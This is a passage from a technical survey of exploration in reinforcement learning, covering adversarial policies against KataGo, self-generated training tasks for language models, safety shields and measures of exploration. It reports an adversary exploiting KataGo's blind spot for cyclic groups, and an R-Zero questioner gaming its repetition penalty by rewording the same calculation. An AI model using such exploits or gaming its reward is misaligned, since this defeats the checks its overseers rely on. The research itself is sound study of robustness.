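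*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) showed how serious the resulting gaps can be. The researchers trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program that had learned mainly through self-play. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The adversary won by exploiting KataGo's errors in evaluating *cyclic groups*, stones connected in a closed ring, rather than by playing Go well. KataGo did not detect the danger to such a group until it was too late to save it. The same adversary also won some games against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn the strategy and use it to beat the programs consistently.

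KataGo's huge number of self-play games therefore poorly covered the positions this opponent would create. A program's strength against ordinary opponents is weak evidence of how well it plays in those positions, because ordinary opponents rarely create them.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. One added hand-constructed cyclic positions to the training data. Another alternated between training an adversary and training the program to resist it. A third replaced the program's neural network with one of a different design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack. The programs had learned to handle the examples they were given, but not to judge rings in general.

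### Systems that set their own tasks

A language model practising mathematics has no fixed game to play, so some systems generate the problems as well as the solutions. Researchers usually start from two 2025 frameworks, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. In Absolute Zero, a model proposes short programs and an interpreter runs them to find the correct outputs, which the model then tries to predict. In R-Zero, one copy of a model writes questions and another answers them, with no outside check on either.

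R-Zero adjusts difficulty through the solver's disagreement with itself, as explained by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*. The solver answers each question several times. If s is the share of answers that match the most common one, the questioner's reward, before a penalty for repetition, is

min(s, 1 − s).

A question earns the maximum of 0.5 if five of ten answers agree, but only 0.1 if nine agree, because it is probably too easy. The system then keeps questions with intermediate agreement and trains the solver to give the majority answer.

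The reward doesn't depend on why the answers disagree, so a question with a missing condition can score as well as a hard one. Li and colleagues ran R-Zero on a 4-billion-parameter model and used a much stronger model to check 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Among the questions R-Zero kept for training, the share was only 28% by the fifth round, so the difficulty filter had made the problem worse.

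The solver's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 34.6 after ten. To test whether invalid questions contributed to the decline, the researchers trained the base model once on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and once on the same set with those 507 repaired. It scored 46.5 with the invalid questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones. Invalid questions therefore explain part of the decline, although the stronger model that repaired them may also have made them more instructive.

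### How the range of tasks narrows

R-Zero's questions also became less varied. The five most common types made up 17% of the solver's training data in the first round and 69% in the fifth.

The system penalises repetition by grouping questions with similar wording and subtracting each group's share of the batch from the reward. But the questioner can avoid most of this penalty by asking for the same calculation with different wording or numbers. Li and colleagues found that the most common type of question was spread over 22 groups. If such a type made up 44% of a batch, each of its questions would lose 0.44, nearly the maximum reward, if they were all in one group, but only 0.02 if they were spread evenly over 22.

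Dineen and colleagues found that nearly all of this narrowing took place between the first and second rounds. It appeared in measures of meaning and learnable content, but a measure of repeated wording stayed flat.

*Vocabulary dropout* blocks a random 15% or 25% of the model's tokens in each batch, apart from those needed for formatting. This keeps the questioner from reusing a fixed template, because some of the template's words may be unavailable in the next batch. For a model with 8 billion parameters, blocking 25% raised the solver's average score on six tests from 39.4 to 43.8. For a model with 4 billion, blocking 25% lowered the score from 38.3 to 36.5, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which preserve entropy in ordinary training, hardly changed the form of the questions.

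Variety didn't make the answers more reliable. The share of questions the questioner answered correctly fell from 56–81% in the first round to 32–39% in the last, both with and without dropout. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of comparisons a question had to pass to count as new, the questions became more varied but the solver learned less, perhaps because the rule also rejected harder versions of familiar problems.

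### Checking the tasks or the answers

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated the check on tasks from the reward for answers. They had a 4-billion-parameter model propose programs and predict their outputs, in a loop like Absolute Zero's. When the check was on, a program entered the training data only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. The solver was rewarded either for correct answers or for agreeing with its other answers. The proposer earned more reward for tasks the solver got wrong, judged against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed.

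The experiment used Python and a small artificial language where every valid program has exactly one output. The table shows final accuracy. Before training, accuracy was about 0.14 in Python and 0.53 in the small language.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer judged by | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Correctness | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
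| On | Agreement | Own claim | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Correctness | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Correctness | Own claim | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Every run with the filter improved, even when the solver's reward did not use the correct answers. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answer every time. In Python, the gap between their agreement and their accuracy reached almost 1 within about 200 steps. Solvers rewarded for correctness also failed in Python, because the proposer wrote programs whose output varied from run to run. In the small language, which rules out such programs, these solvers stayed near their starting level.

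The filter provides outside information because it runs each program in a real interpreter. The experiment supports checking tasks before checking answers, but it doesn't show that a model can do without either check. R-Zero has no interpreter for its written questions, which makes an equally strict filter much harder to build.

When the filter admitted just 5% of the programs that failed its test, the gap between agreement and accuracy on the training data rose from 0.16 to 0.44, while test accuracy barely changed. At 40%, accuracy on the trained task fell to 0.004, yet an average over several kinds of task still looked normal. Even with the strict filter, the solver eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks were usable, and the solver had already learned what it could from the stored ones. Loosening the filter didn't help, since tasks were unusable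 mainly because they were too easy or too hard for the solver.

### When the generator and the judge share their errors

A majority vote reduces random errors but strengthens systematic ones. If a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time, the majority of nine independent answers is right 73% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time. Training on the majority answer pushes the model further towards whichever answer it already prefers, so the next vote appears more certain.

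By the tenth round of Li and colleagues' R-Zero run, the majority answer was correct for only 2% of the valid questions, so the solver was learning mostly wrong answers even from these. Chen and colleagues describe a related finding by Tan and colleagues that rewards based on a model's confidence gave too much credit to its confident mistakes.

Li and colleagues' system, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions. During the loop, the solver rejects questions it classifies as invalid, and a frozen copy of the original model compares questions to detect repetition. After ten rounds, R-Quest scored 51.9 on the mathematics tests, 17 points above R-Zero, and its majority answers to valid questions were correct 55% of the time. Its performance eventually collapsed without the validity check, but declined only mildly without the repetition check.

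However, R-Quest uses some labels from outside the loop. A stronger model labelled the questions used to train the solver to judge whether a question is valid, and each later round mixes in some of these labelled examples. This resembles the rucksack loop that keeps receiving a few real measurements.

*MM-Zero* (2026), a system that trains models on self-generated images and questions without outside data, improved for longer than R-Zero. Its average accuracy was still rising in the fifth round, but five rounds are too few to show that the loop would remain stable.

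### Ageing judges and critics

A judge that was reliable at the start can become less useful as the system changes. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a policy, its task generator and its judge can adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stalls or falls. Freezing the judge keeps it from drifting with them, but it may then be unable to tell good answers from better ones.

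*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a loop that includes open-ended tasks such as creative writing. One model writes tasks, another answers them, and a judge scores the answers. When the judge trained alongside the solver, the solver improved for all ten rounds. With a frozen judge, the solver kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 1.7 points lower on tasks with checkable answers and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones.

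Chu and colleagues train the judge on pairs of answers ranked by how the models produced them, so that it doesn't learn from its own judgments. They assume that the solver's answer is better than the task-writer's, because only the solver is trained to answer, and that an answer assembled from solved subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt. An outside model's rankings matched the first assumption in 88% of the first round's comparisons and about 66% later. They matched the second only 21% of the time at first, but about 70–80% later, once the solver could handle the subtasks. Many of the early labels were therefore wrong. The judge also started from an existing reward model, so the loop began with outside information about what makes an answer good.

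A *critic*, which gives written advice on an attempt, can become outdated in a different way. In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to shop online, do simulated household tasks, run simulated science experiments and search for information. The agents' typical mistakes changed during training, so advice suited to early mistakes could be useless later. The table shows the scores of a 4-billion-parameter agent trained without a critic, with a frozen critic, and with a critic trained alongside the agent.

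| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Learning critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Search | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

On household and science tasks, the agent did worse with the frozen critic than with no critic. Ageing may not explain the whole difference, because a critic frozen from the start also never learns to give advice on these tasks. The shopping results fit the ageing explanation better, since the agent with the frozen critic did well early in training and fell behind later. The learning critic was rewarded when its advice raised the agent's score in the environment, so it had an outside standard that a judge trained only on the loop's own answers would lack.

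## Exploration when mistakes are costly or permanent

*Safe exploration* is the problem of learning about an environment without making a fatal mistake. If the camping shop shows the kettle to 500 visitors who don't want it, it loses some clicks and can show something else the next day. But a robot that drives onto a frozen pond to find out whether the ice will hold may fall through and be unable to explore again.

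### What the usual guarantees assume

Low-regret exploration rules keep trying an action until the data rule it out. UCB1, for example, may give courier B about 460 of the shop's first 10,000 parcels. If each of those deliveries had a 1% chance of burning down the warehouse, the shop would have about a 1% chance of getting through all 460 without a fire.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes agents can recover from their mistakes. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use an example with two actions to show why some assumption is necessary. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Swapping the actions' outcomes turns a rule's good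 choices into bad ones, so any rule fails at least half the time in one of the two versions. An agent that chooses wrongly then has accurate data about its mistake but can't use it to recover.

The 2025 paper sorts the assumptions that make guarantees possible:

- **Recoverable mistakes.** Some theories reset the agent at intervals, as the deep-sea boat starts again in every episode. Others assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Still others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current position. By that standard a wrecked robot does perfectly, because nothing it does matters any more.
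- **Prior knowledge.** The agent knows which actions are catastrophic, or knows one safe policy.
- **Outside help.** The agent can ask someone what to do.

### Why an agent that must succeed everywhere tries everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that a seemingly modest guarantee can lead to an agent being destroyed or incapacitated. The guarantee is that the agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position, with probability 1. This seems modest because the agent may make any number of mistakes first.

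Cohen and colleagues' main assumption, called No Heaven, is that no course of action in the true environment brings close to the maximum reward forever. They prove that the agent carries out every fixed plan, such as driving off a quay at full speed, infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries the plan three times and never again. A second world could be identical to the real one except that a fourth attempt brings maximum reward forever. Because the agent never makes that attempt, it sees the same data and behaves the same way in both worlds. In the second world it therefore passes up the maximum reward forever, which contradicts the guarantee. The second world is absurd, but the agent's data can never rule it out. A greedy learner trapped by a decoy also has a belief that its data never refutes, but that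 belief stops it from exploring, whereas here the unrefuted possibility forces the agent to continue.

If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or left without recurring opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it became unable to harm itself. They prove a similar result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

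The theorem doesn't specify when the disaster will happen, and it applies only to agents that can't exclude any computable world in advance. A Bayesian agent that weighs worlds by their probability can avoid the disaster by ceasing to explore. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always earns 0.5. Another action earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks this step is as likely to come as not. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the action earns nothing at step 100, any later attempt is worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying it. It would therefore miss rewards that begin at step 200.

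### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that explores only by handing control to a mentor, such as a pilot or a surgeon. The more information it expects to gain from the mentor's next actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, it can gain only a finite amount of information, so the probability of handing over goes to zero. In the limit, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor.

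Mentee, an agent that can hand control to a mentor, ran on a 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control in about 7% of steps and earned more reward than the mentor. It also outperformed three asymptotically optimal agents, including one that used Thompson sampling. All three explored until they fell into traps.

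However, Mentee is safe only while it explores. When it acts on its own beliefs, it can still generalise badly and enter a trap. It also gets data only from places that the mentor's actions or its own best guesses lead to.

Mentee reasons about every computable world, which only an idealised agent can do. Plaut and colleagues instead assume *local generalisation*, meaning that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Before acting, their algorithm asks for help unless the mentor has recommended the same action in a similar enough situation. If the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the algorithm asks for help both go to zero. They also prove that if the policy is not simple enough, an algorithm may have to ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

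The number of questions depends heavily on how many features describe a situation. With n features, the number grows over T steps roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants, a million steps require about 32,000 questions with one feature and 530,000 with ten. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so an agent can satisfy it without ever finding a better action than those the mentor takes.

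### Cost limits and known-safe sets

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost to each step and caps the expected total. A cap of 0.01 crashes per episode allows a robot to crash 100 times in 10,000 episodes. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, consider such a limit too weak for tasks where a single collision can be catastrophic. The robot may also exceed the cap while it learns what causes crashes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell cite two methods that are guaranteed to satisfy initially unknown constraints, but both start with a safe policy, reset the agent periodically and observe every cost.

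Cost limits can also produce a hot stove effect. After a few unlucky crashes on a safe road, the learner may never find out that the road is safe.

Another approach starts with a small set of situations and actions known to be safe and gradually enlarges it. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) alternates between runs that collect data to enlarge the set and separate runs that certify it. If the system leaves the set, the run ends or the system resets, so this method also relies on recovery.

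Methods that explore only in small, safe steps can't reach a safe region that lies beyond a dangerous one. Suppose an engineer raises a machine's speed gradually and stops when it starts to shake badly at 50 turns per second. The machine may run smoothly above 60, but the engineer can't get there in small steps without passing through the dangerous speeds. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also considers exploring beyond the actions currently allowed, and accepts a trade-off between safety and exploration.

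### Filters and the data they leave behind

A *safety filter*, or *shield*, checks each action a policy proposes and replaces any that are unsafe. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shielded agents on a slippery grid with lava earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. An unshielded agent also learned the task reasonably well but kept falling in throughout training.

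If the filter blocks a safe action, the agent can never discover that the action is safe. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) warns that an inaccurate shield may discard the best safe actions.

Filters also make the data less varied than the policy's proposals. If a filter caps a robot arm's speed at 1, proposals of 1.2, 2 and 5 all become 1 and have identical results. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. If the proposals follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, half the executed speeds are exactly 1, and the variance of all executed speeds is about a third of the proposals' variance.

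An engineer then has to decide whether to store the proposed action or the executed one. If the log holds the proposals, a speed of 5 looks harmless because the filter kept it from being executed. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) notes that a learner can therefore overvalue unsafe proposals, which becomes dangerous if someone later removes the filter. The paper's method instead learns from the executed actions and gives extra weight to those where the filter intervened. But executed actions alone contain no data on speeds above 1. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), policies that got no feedback about blocked actions failed to learn the safety constraints. With a strict shield, penalizing each blocked action greatly reduced violations.

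Aliasing can also remove the training signal. If the filter is part of the policy network, the signal has to pass back through it. Changing a proposal from 2 to 2.1 leaves the executed speed at 1, so the signal in that direction is zero. If the filter is treated as part of the environment, a second network estimates the value of each proposal and partly smooths over the flat region. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did more harm when the filter was part of the policy network, but that suitable remedies could close the gap between the two designs.

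One remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. If the limit is 1, a proposal of 5 is penalized four times as much as a proposal of 2, so the policy learns to move back towards the permitted range. According to *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training can stall even in the second design if aliasing covers much of the action range early on, and this penalty restores the learning signal.

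### Failures that the filter causes

In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a shield that corrects a robot's actions can cause failures that then enter the log. Their simulated robot had to move a mango without disturbing a protected object. They ran the same policy twice from each of 46 starting states, once with the shield's corrections executed and once with them only recorded. Executing the corrections turned five failures into successes but eight successes into failures, so total successes fell from 40 to 37.

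With the shield active, nine attempts failed, each after running to the limit of 300 steps, which left 2,700 records of failed attempts in the log. The shield had ruined eight of the nine, and those eight produced 2,400 of the records (88.9%). A policy trained on these failures would learn mostly about situations it gets into only when the shield pushes it there. However, the percentage comes from only nine attempts. The shield ruined eight attempts and rescued five, a difference that could easily be chance, so this test doesn't show that the shield lowers the success rate.

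In a harder task, the robot had to pick up an onion close to some bottles. The unshielded policy succeeded 81.3% of the time and rarely touched the bottles. Adding the shield cut the success rate to 1.3%, because it kept pulling the gripper away from the bottles and therefore from the onion. A shield given the objects' exact positions did no better, so errors in locating the bottles can't fully explain the drop.

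In *observe-only* collection, the policy stays in control, and the shield's corrections are logged but not applied. On the mango task, this produced 430 records from well before a dangerous approach, compared with 163 when the shield was active. After training on the observe-only data, the policy's success rate on a hard apple task rose from 8% to 34%. No policy trained on the other data passed the researchers' check for excessive error on held-out records, though the comparison used only one training run and check sets of different sizes.

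With two rounds of observe-only data, the full method raised the average success rate across ten tasks from 66.0% to 74.5% and cut the contact cost caused by the policy by 36%. Running the shield live cut that cost slightly more but lowered the success rate to 49.1%. The content of the corrections explains only part of the gain. On the hard apple task, the full method reached 34.2%, and a version that randomised the corrections' direction still reached 20.0%.

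During observe-only collection, the shield does not prevent the policy's risky actions. This is harmless in a simulator but dangerous in a kitchen with people in it.

### Learning the filter inside a model

Engineers usually need detailed knowledge of a machine to build a filter for it. Eisele and colleagues' method, Dyna-SAuR, needs only a definition of failure and some initial data. It repeats three steps:

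1. Fit an ensemble of world models to the data and mark the region where their epistemic uncertainty is low.
2. Train a filter in simulation to avoid both failures and the uncertain region, while blocking as few actions as possible.
3. Train a control policy behind this filter, partly on the real system, and add the real data to the store.

As data accumulate, the well-understood region grows and the next filter can allow more. The researchers tested the method on a cart that had to balance a pole and reach a goal near its physical limits, and on a simulated two-legged walker. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than any of the three comparison methods, and it failed at most once in each run with the cart. It earned at least as much reward as the two with safety mechanisms, but less than the third, which had none.

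The filter keeps the system out of the uncertain states that SOMBRL's bonus would lead it into, so the system may not discover a good way of walking that lies beyond a wide uncertain region. The walker's performance levelled off, and Eisele and colleagues say the method is limited in how well it can expand the known region in high-dimensional problems. Like other ensemble methods, the filter doesn't detect errors that all its models share, so it could allow a fatal action.

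### Asking people about simulated behaviour

Often nobody can write down a full definition of failure in advance. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe ReQueST, a method that asks people to rate imagined behaviour before the agent acts. It first trains a world model on existing data, such as safe demonstrations. It then uses this model to generate four kinds of behaviour for people to rate:

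- behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees
- behaviour with high predicted reward, which may expose mistakes that the agent would exploit
- behaviour with low predicted reward, which supplies examples of unsafe states
- behaviour unlike anything rated so far

In one experiment, agents started in one corner of a map during training and in the opposite corner, near a trap, during testing. Agents that learned by acting had gone straight to the goal during training, so they had no data about the trap. ReQueST had collected ratings of hypothetical visits to the trap, and with enough ratings its agent stopped crashing altogether. Simulated users provided the ratings in these experiments.

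ReQueST can't reveal a danger that its world model doesn't contain. If the model was trained without data on thin ice, it may show a robot safely crossing a frozen pond, and a person would reasonably approve. The person's ratings teach the system what people want, but not how ice behaves. Leike and Reddy acknowledge that a suitable model can be hard to obtain for visually complex worlds.

### Who bears the cost of a trial

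A company that tests its own robot pays for the crashes and benefits from the data, but when a system learns from patients or users, a trial may harm one person and benefit someone else. The bandit model fits a hospital that treats one patient after another well, because one patient's outcome doesn't affect the next patient's condition. The hospital's algorithm can therefore recover from a serious error that permanently harms a patient.

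Regret doesn't capture this difference because it adds up losses without regard to who suffers them. Suppose the shop's 10,000 parcels were patients, the two couriers were treatments and a late delivery were a death. UCB1 might give the worse treatment to 460 people, which would cause about 184 avoidable deaths. The greedy rule would cause nearly 300 on average, mostly in the few hospitals that settled on the worse treatment. Refusing to experiment therefore shifts much of the harm to later patients, who have no way of knowing that a better treatment exists.

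At the start of a trial, random assignment does not worsen a patient's expected outcome, because no evidence favours either treatment. The patient's interest and the need for data begin to conflict when the results favour one treatment but are still too few to settle the question. If patients then choose for themselves, most will probably pick the treatment that looks better, and together they may act as greedily as the customers on a review platform. Requiring consent can therefore reduce the data collected, but experimenting without it exposes people to a risk they had no chance to refuse.

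The burden of exploration can also fall more heavily on small groups. If a system needs 50 trials to judge a treatment in each group, it experiments on half of a group of 100 but only 0.5% of a group of 10,000. Without those trials, members of the small group may get whatever works for the majority.

For most users of a recommender, a bad trial wastes a few minutes, and people in the film experiment did not noticeably mind one or two random suggestions. But the average effect can be small even when a few people are seriously harmed. If a platform tests gambling videos on random users, it may start a habit in some of them that it can't undo by removing the videos the next day.

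## Measuring what a system has explored

A system's own data can't show what would have happened if it had tried other options. If an online camping shop has never shown visitors a folding kettle, its log looks the same whether or not they would have clicked on it. A measure of exploration therefore needs something besides the log, such as a list of the ways the environment might behave, an assumption about which items are alike, a checker that recognises correct answers, or new data.

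### Entropy and other measures of spread

The simplest measures describe how widely a system's data spread. If d(s) is the share of time that the system spends in state s, the entropy of its visited states is

−Σ d(s) log₂ d(s).

A system that stays in one state has an entropy of zero, and one that divides its time equally among 1,024 states has an entropy of 10 bits. The calculation needs only a list of states and how often the system was in each.

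High entropy doesn't guarantee useful data. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, give an example in which every policy with the highest entropy learns nothing. In effect, an agent starts in a hall with two buttons, and each button sends it to one of two rooms, where it stays. The Test button always leads to the same room, but hidden wiring determines which. The Random button leads to either room with equal chance. If the hall gets 10% of the weight in the calculation, the entropy over many runs is 1.37 bits for an agent that presses Random and 0.47 bits for one that presses Test. Only the agent that presses Test learns about the wiring. The other agent's data cover both rooms equally but contain no record of Test, so the coverage ratio is infinite for any policy that presses Test.

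Data with lower entropy can also be more useful. Suppose the shop has 1,000 items and 10,000 test displays. If it spreads the displays evenly, each item gets 10 displays and the entropy is about 10 bits. If the staff correctly guess that the best item is one of five, they can show each of those five items 2,000 times. The entropy is then 2.3 bits, but the coverage ratio for always showing the best item falls from 1,000 to 5. If they guess wrong, the ratio is infinite.

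Some measures track changes in the system's beliefs instead. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, there are 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in four unknown bits. One policy reveals all four bits at once, and another reveals only three, one at a time. If the measure adds up the absolute changes in the worlds' probabilities, the first policy scores 1.875 and the second scores 3, because several small changes can add up to more than one large one. Expected information gain ranks the policies correctly, with 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second.

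Viteri and colleagues propose a stricter comparison. One policy explores at least as well as another if its log is enough to simulate the other policy's log as accurately as desired, whichever possible world is the true one. Using this comparison requires specifying the possible worlds in full. Viteri and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can compute a score based on this comparison for every policy.

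Spread is hard to estimate when a state consists of many numbers. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2020), in *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?*, tested several measures on artificial data with 25 dimensions. Dividing each dimension in half would create about 34 million cells, so a million records would leave at least 97% of them empty. Two other measures, one based on the size of the smallest box around the data and the other on the data's total variance, missed the large empty region between two clusters of points that were moved apart.

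Hollenstein and colleagues proposed a measure that compares the data with an even spread over the whole space. They tried two standard estimators for it. Only one detected points piling up at the edges of the space, but the other seemed to work better when the clusters moved apart. An engineer could therefore reach different conclusions about the same data depending on the estimator.

### Estimated coverage ratios

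The coverage ratio compares the data with the policy of interest rather than with an even spread. If the shop knows its mix of visitors and has logged its propensities, it can calculate the ratio for any policy that chooses one display per visit. In a task with many steps, an engineer must also estimate how often the policy would reach each state. The estimate requires a world model or a trial run, and the model is least reliable where the data are thin.

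Estimates from raw counts are also unreliable for rare events. Suppose a policy would show the stove to returning visitors in 10% of its displays, but this pair has a probability of only 0.01% in the logged data. The true ratio for the pair is 1,000. In a log of 10,000 displays, the pair has a 37% chance of never appearing, which makes the estimated ratio infinite, a 37% chance of appearing once, which gives the correct ratio, and an 18% chance of appearing twice, which gives 500. Adding an imaginary record to every pair avoids infinite estimates, but it also hides pairs that the system never tries.

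Even an exact ratio applies to only one policy, and the best policy is unknown.

### Distinct solutions and pass@k

For a language model, an engineer can count how many distinct solutions it finds to a problem. This requires a rule for when two solutions are the same, and a poor rule can count repeated solutions as distinct. R-Zero's questioner, for example, asked for the same calculation in many different wordings. The count rises with the number of attempts, so a comparison must give each model the same number. Distinct solutions can also be wrong. If a model gives 12 different answers to a sum, at least 11 are incorrect.

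Pass@k measures success directly, but it needs a checker. The obvious estimate takes the share of correct answers, p, and calculates 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is too low on average. A better method generates n answers, where n is at least k, and counts the correct ones, c. The estimate is then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the probability that k answers chosen at random from the n are all wrong. Every such set of k is a fair sample of k attempts, so the estimate is right on average.

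Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 answers right and k is 5. There are C(8, 5) = 56 ways to choose five wrong answers and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose any five, so the estimated pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^5 gives 67% instead. If the model's true success rate is 20%, its true pass@5 is also 67%. Over many sets of 10 answers, however, the first estimate averages 67% and the second averages 59%.

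Pass@k can be high without any useful exploration. A model that guesses at random among four options has a pass@16 of 99%. Pass@k also counts a problem as solved after one correct answer, so it doesn't measure how many different methods a model can use. Both limits matter in the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new solutions, because the evidence is mostly pass@k results.

### Exploration potential

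None of these measures considers how much a gap in the data could cost. Leike (2016), in *Exploration Potential*, defined one that does. It requires a set of possible worlds ν and the probability w(ν) of each, given the data so far. The exploration potential is

EP = Σ w(ν) · |V(ν) − V̂(ν)|,

where V(ν) is the reward that world ν's best policy would earn in that world, and V̂(ν) is the reward that the system's current model predicts for the same policy.

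Suppose the shop knows that courier A delivers 70% of parcels on time, and thinks courier B's rate is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. Its model predicts 70% for both. If B's rate is 50%, A is the best choice, and the model's prediction for A is right. If B's rate is 90%, B is the best choice, and the model's prediction for B is off by 0.2. The exploration potential is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If B's rate were instead equally likely to be 50% or 60%, A would be best either way and the potential would be zero. The shop has one bit of uncertainty about B in both cases, but resolving it could improve deliveries only in the first.

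Leike proves that the reward lost by following the model's greedy policy is at most the exploration potential (EP) divided by the probability of the true world, plus the model's error in predicting that policy's reward. This error vanishes as the system follows the policy and learns to predict its results. A system whose EP has fallen to zero can therefore safely become greedy, as long as the true world keeps a reasonable probability. Conversely, if every possible world has one policy that is clearly best, a system that learns to act optimally in all of them must drive its EP to zero.

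The system can calculate its own potential without knowing the true world, but the result depends on its prior beliefs. If the shop thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that B's rate is 90% and otherwise believes it is 50%, its potential is 0.0004. If the true rate is 90%, the shop still loses 0.2 on-time deliveries per parcel by using A. This loss is within the bound of 0.4, which is 0.0004 divided by 0.001, but the shop doesn't know which world's probability to divide by.

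In a small bandit experiment, a rule that always chose actions to reduce exploration potential had lower average regret after 10,000 steps than UCB1, but higher than Thompson sampling. Calculating exploration potential exactly takes too much computation for large problems, so Leike suggests estimating it from a few randomly generated worlds.

### Training new learners on the same data

One system may learn more than another because it collects more records (*throughput*), because its records are more informative (*exploration quality*), or because it learns more from each record (*learning efficiency*). An engineer can compare exploration quality by giving several explorers the same number of steps, then training new learners of the same kind on each explorer's data.

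In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) used a framework called ExORL to collect data from simulated robots with nine methods, none of which received a task reward. The researchers then chose a task, calculated its reward for every stored step, and trained a new policy on the labeled data without collecting more. They could reuse the same data for other tasks. Similarly, a shop that recorded both clicks and returns could use the same log to train one recommender to increase clicks and another to reduce returns.

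One study compared data from a reward-free explorer with data from an agent that had learned to stand, both collected on a simulated walking robot. Across four tasks (standing, walking, running and flipping), policies trained on the explorer's data scored 106% higher on average than those trained on the standing agent's data. On tasks the standing agent had not practised, a mixture with only 25% exploratory data worked nearly as well as exploratory data alone.

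But wider exploration did not always help. For a robot arm reaching for a target, random actions produced better data than any of the eight exploration methods, which moved the arm into useless positions outside its workspace. The best kind of data also depended on the learning algorithm. TD3, an ordinary algorithm, did best on exploratory data, while a conservative version designed for fixed datasets did best on data from a single task.

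Lambert, Wulfmeier and colleagues ran a similar test on 14 tasks with one learning algorithm in *The Challenges of Exploration for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Random actions came close to the curiosity methods on average, but there were large differences on individual tasks. The table shows scores out of about 1,000 after training on five million steps. The "best explorer" column uses the best method for each task, which favours the explorers.

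| Task | Random actions | Best explorer | Agent trained on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch a ball in a cup | 943 | 978 | 986 |
| Same, with harder exploration | 0 | 965 | 975 |
| Turn an object with a finger | 822 | 984 | 984 |
| Walk | 147 | 456 | 980 |

Lambert and colleagues found that the size of a dataset predicted the final score better than the amount of reward in it, so if datasets differ in size, a system that only collected more data can easily appear to have explored better. They also warn that poor results may reflect the limits of their learning algorithm instead of the data.

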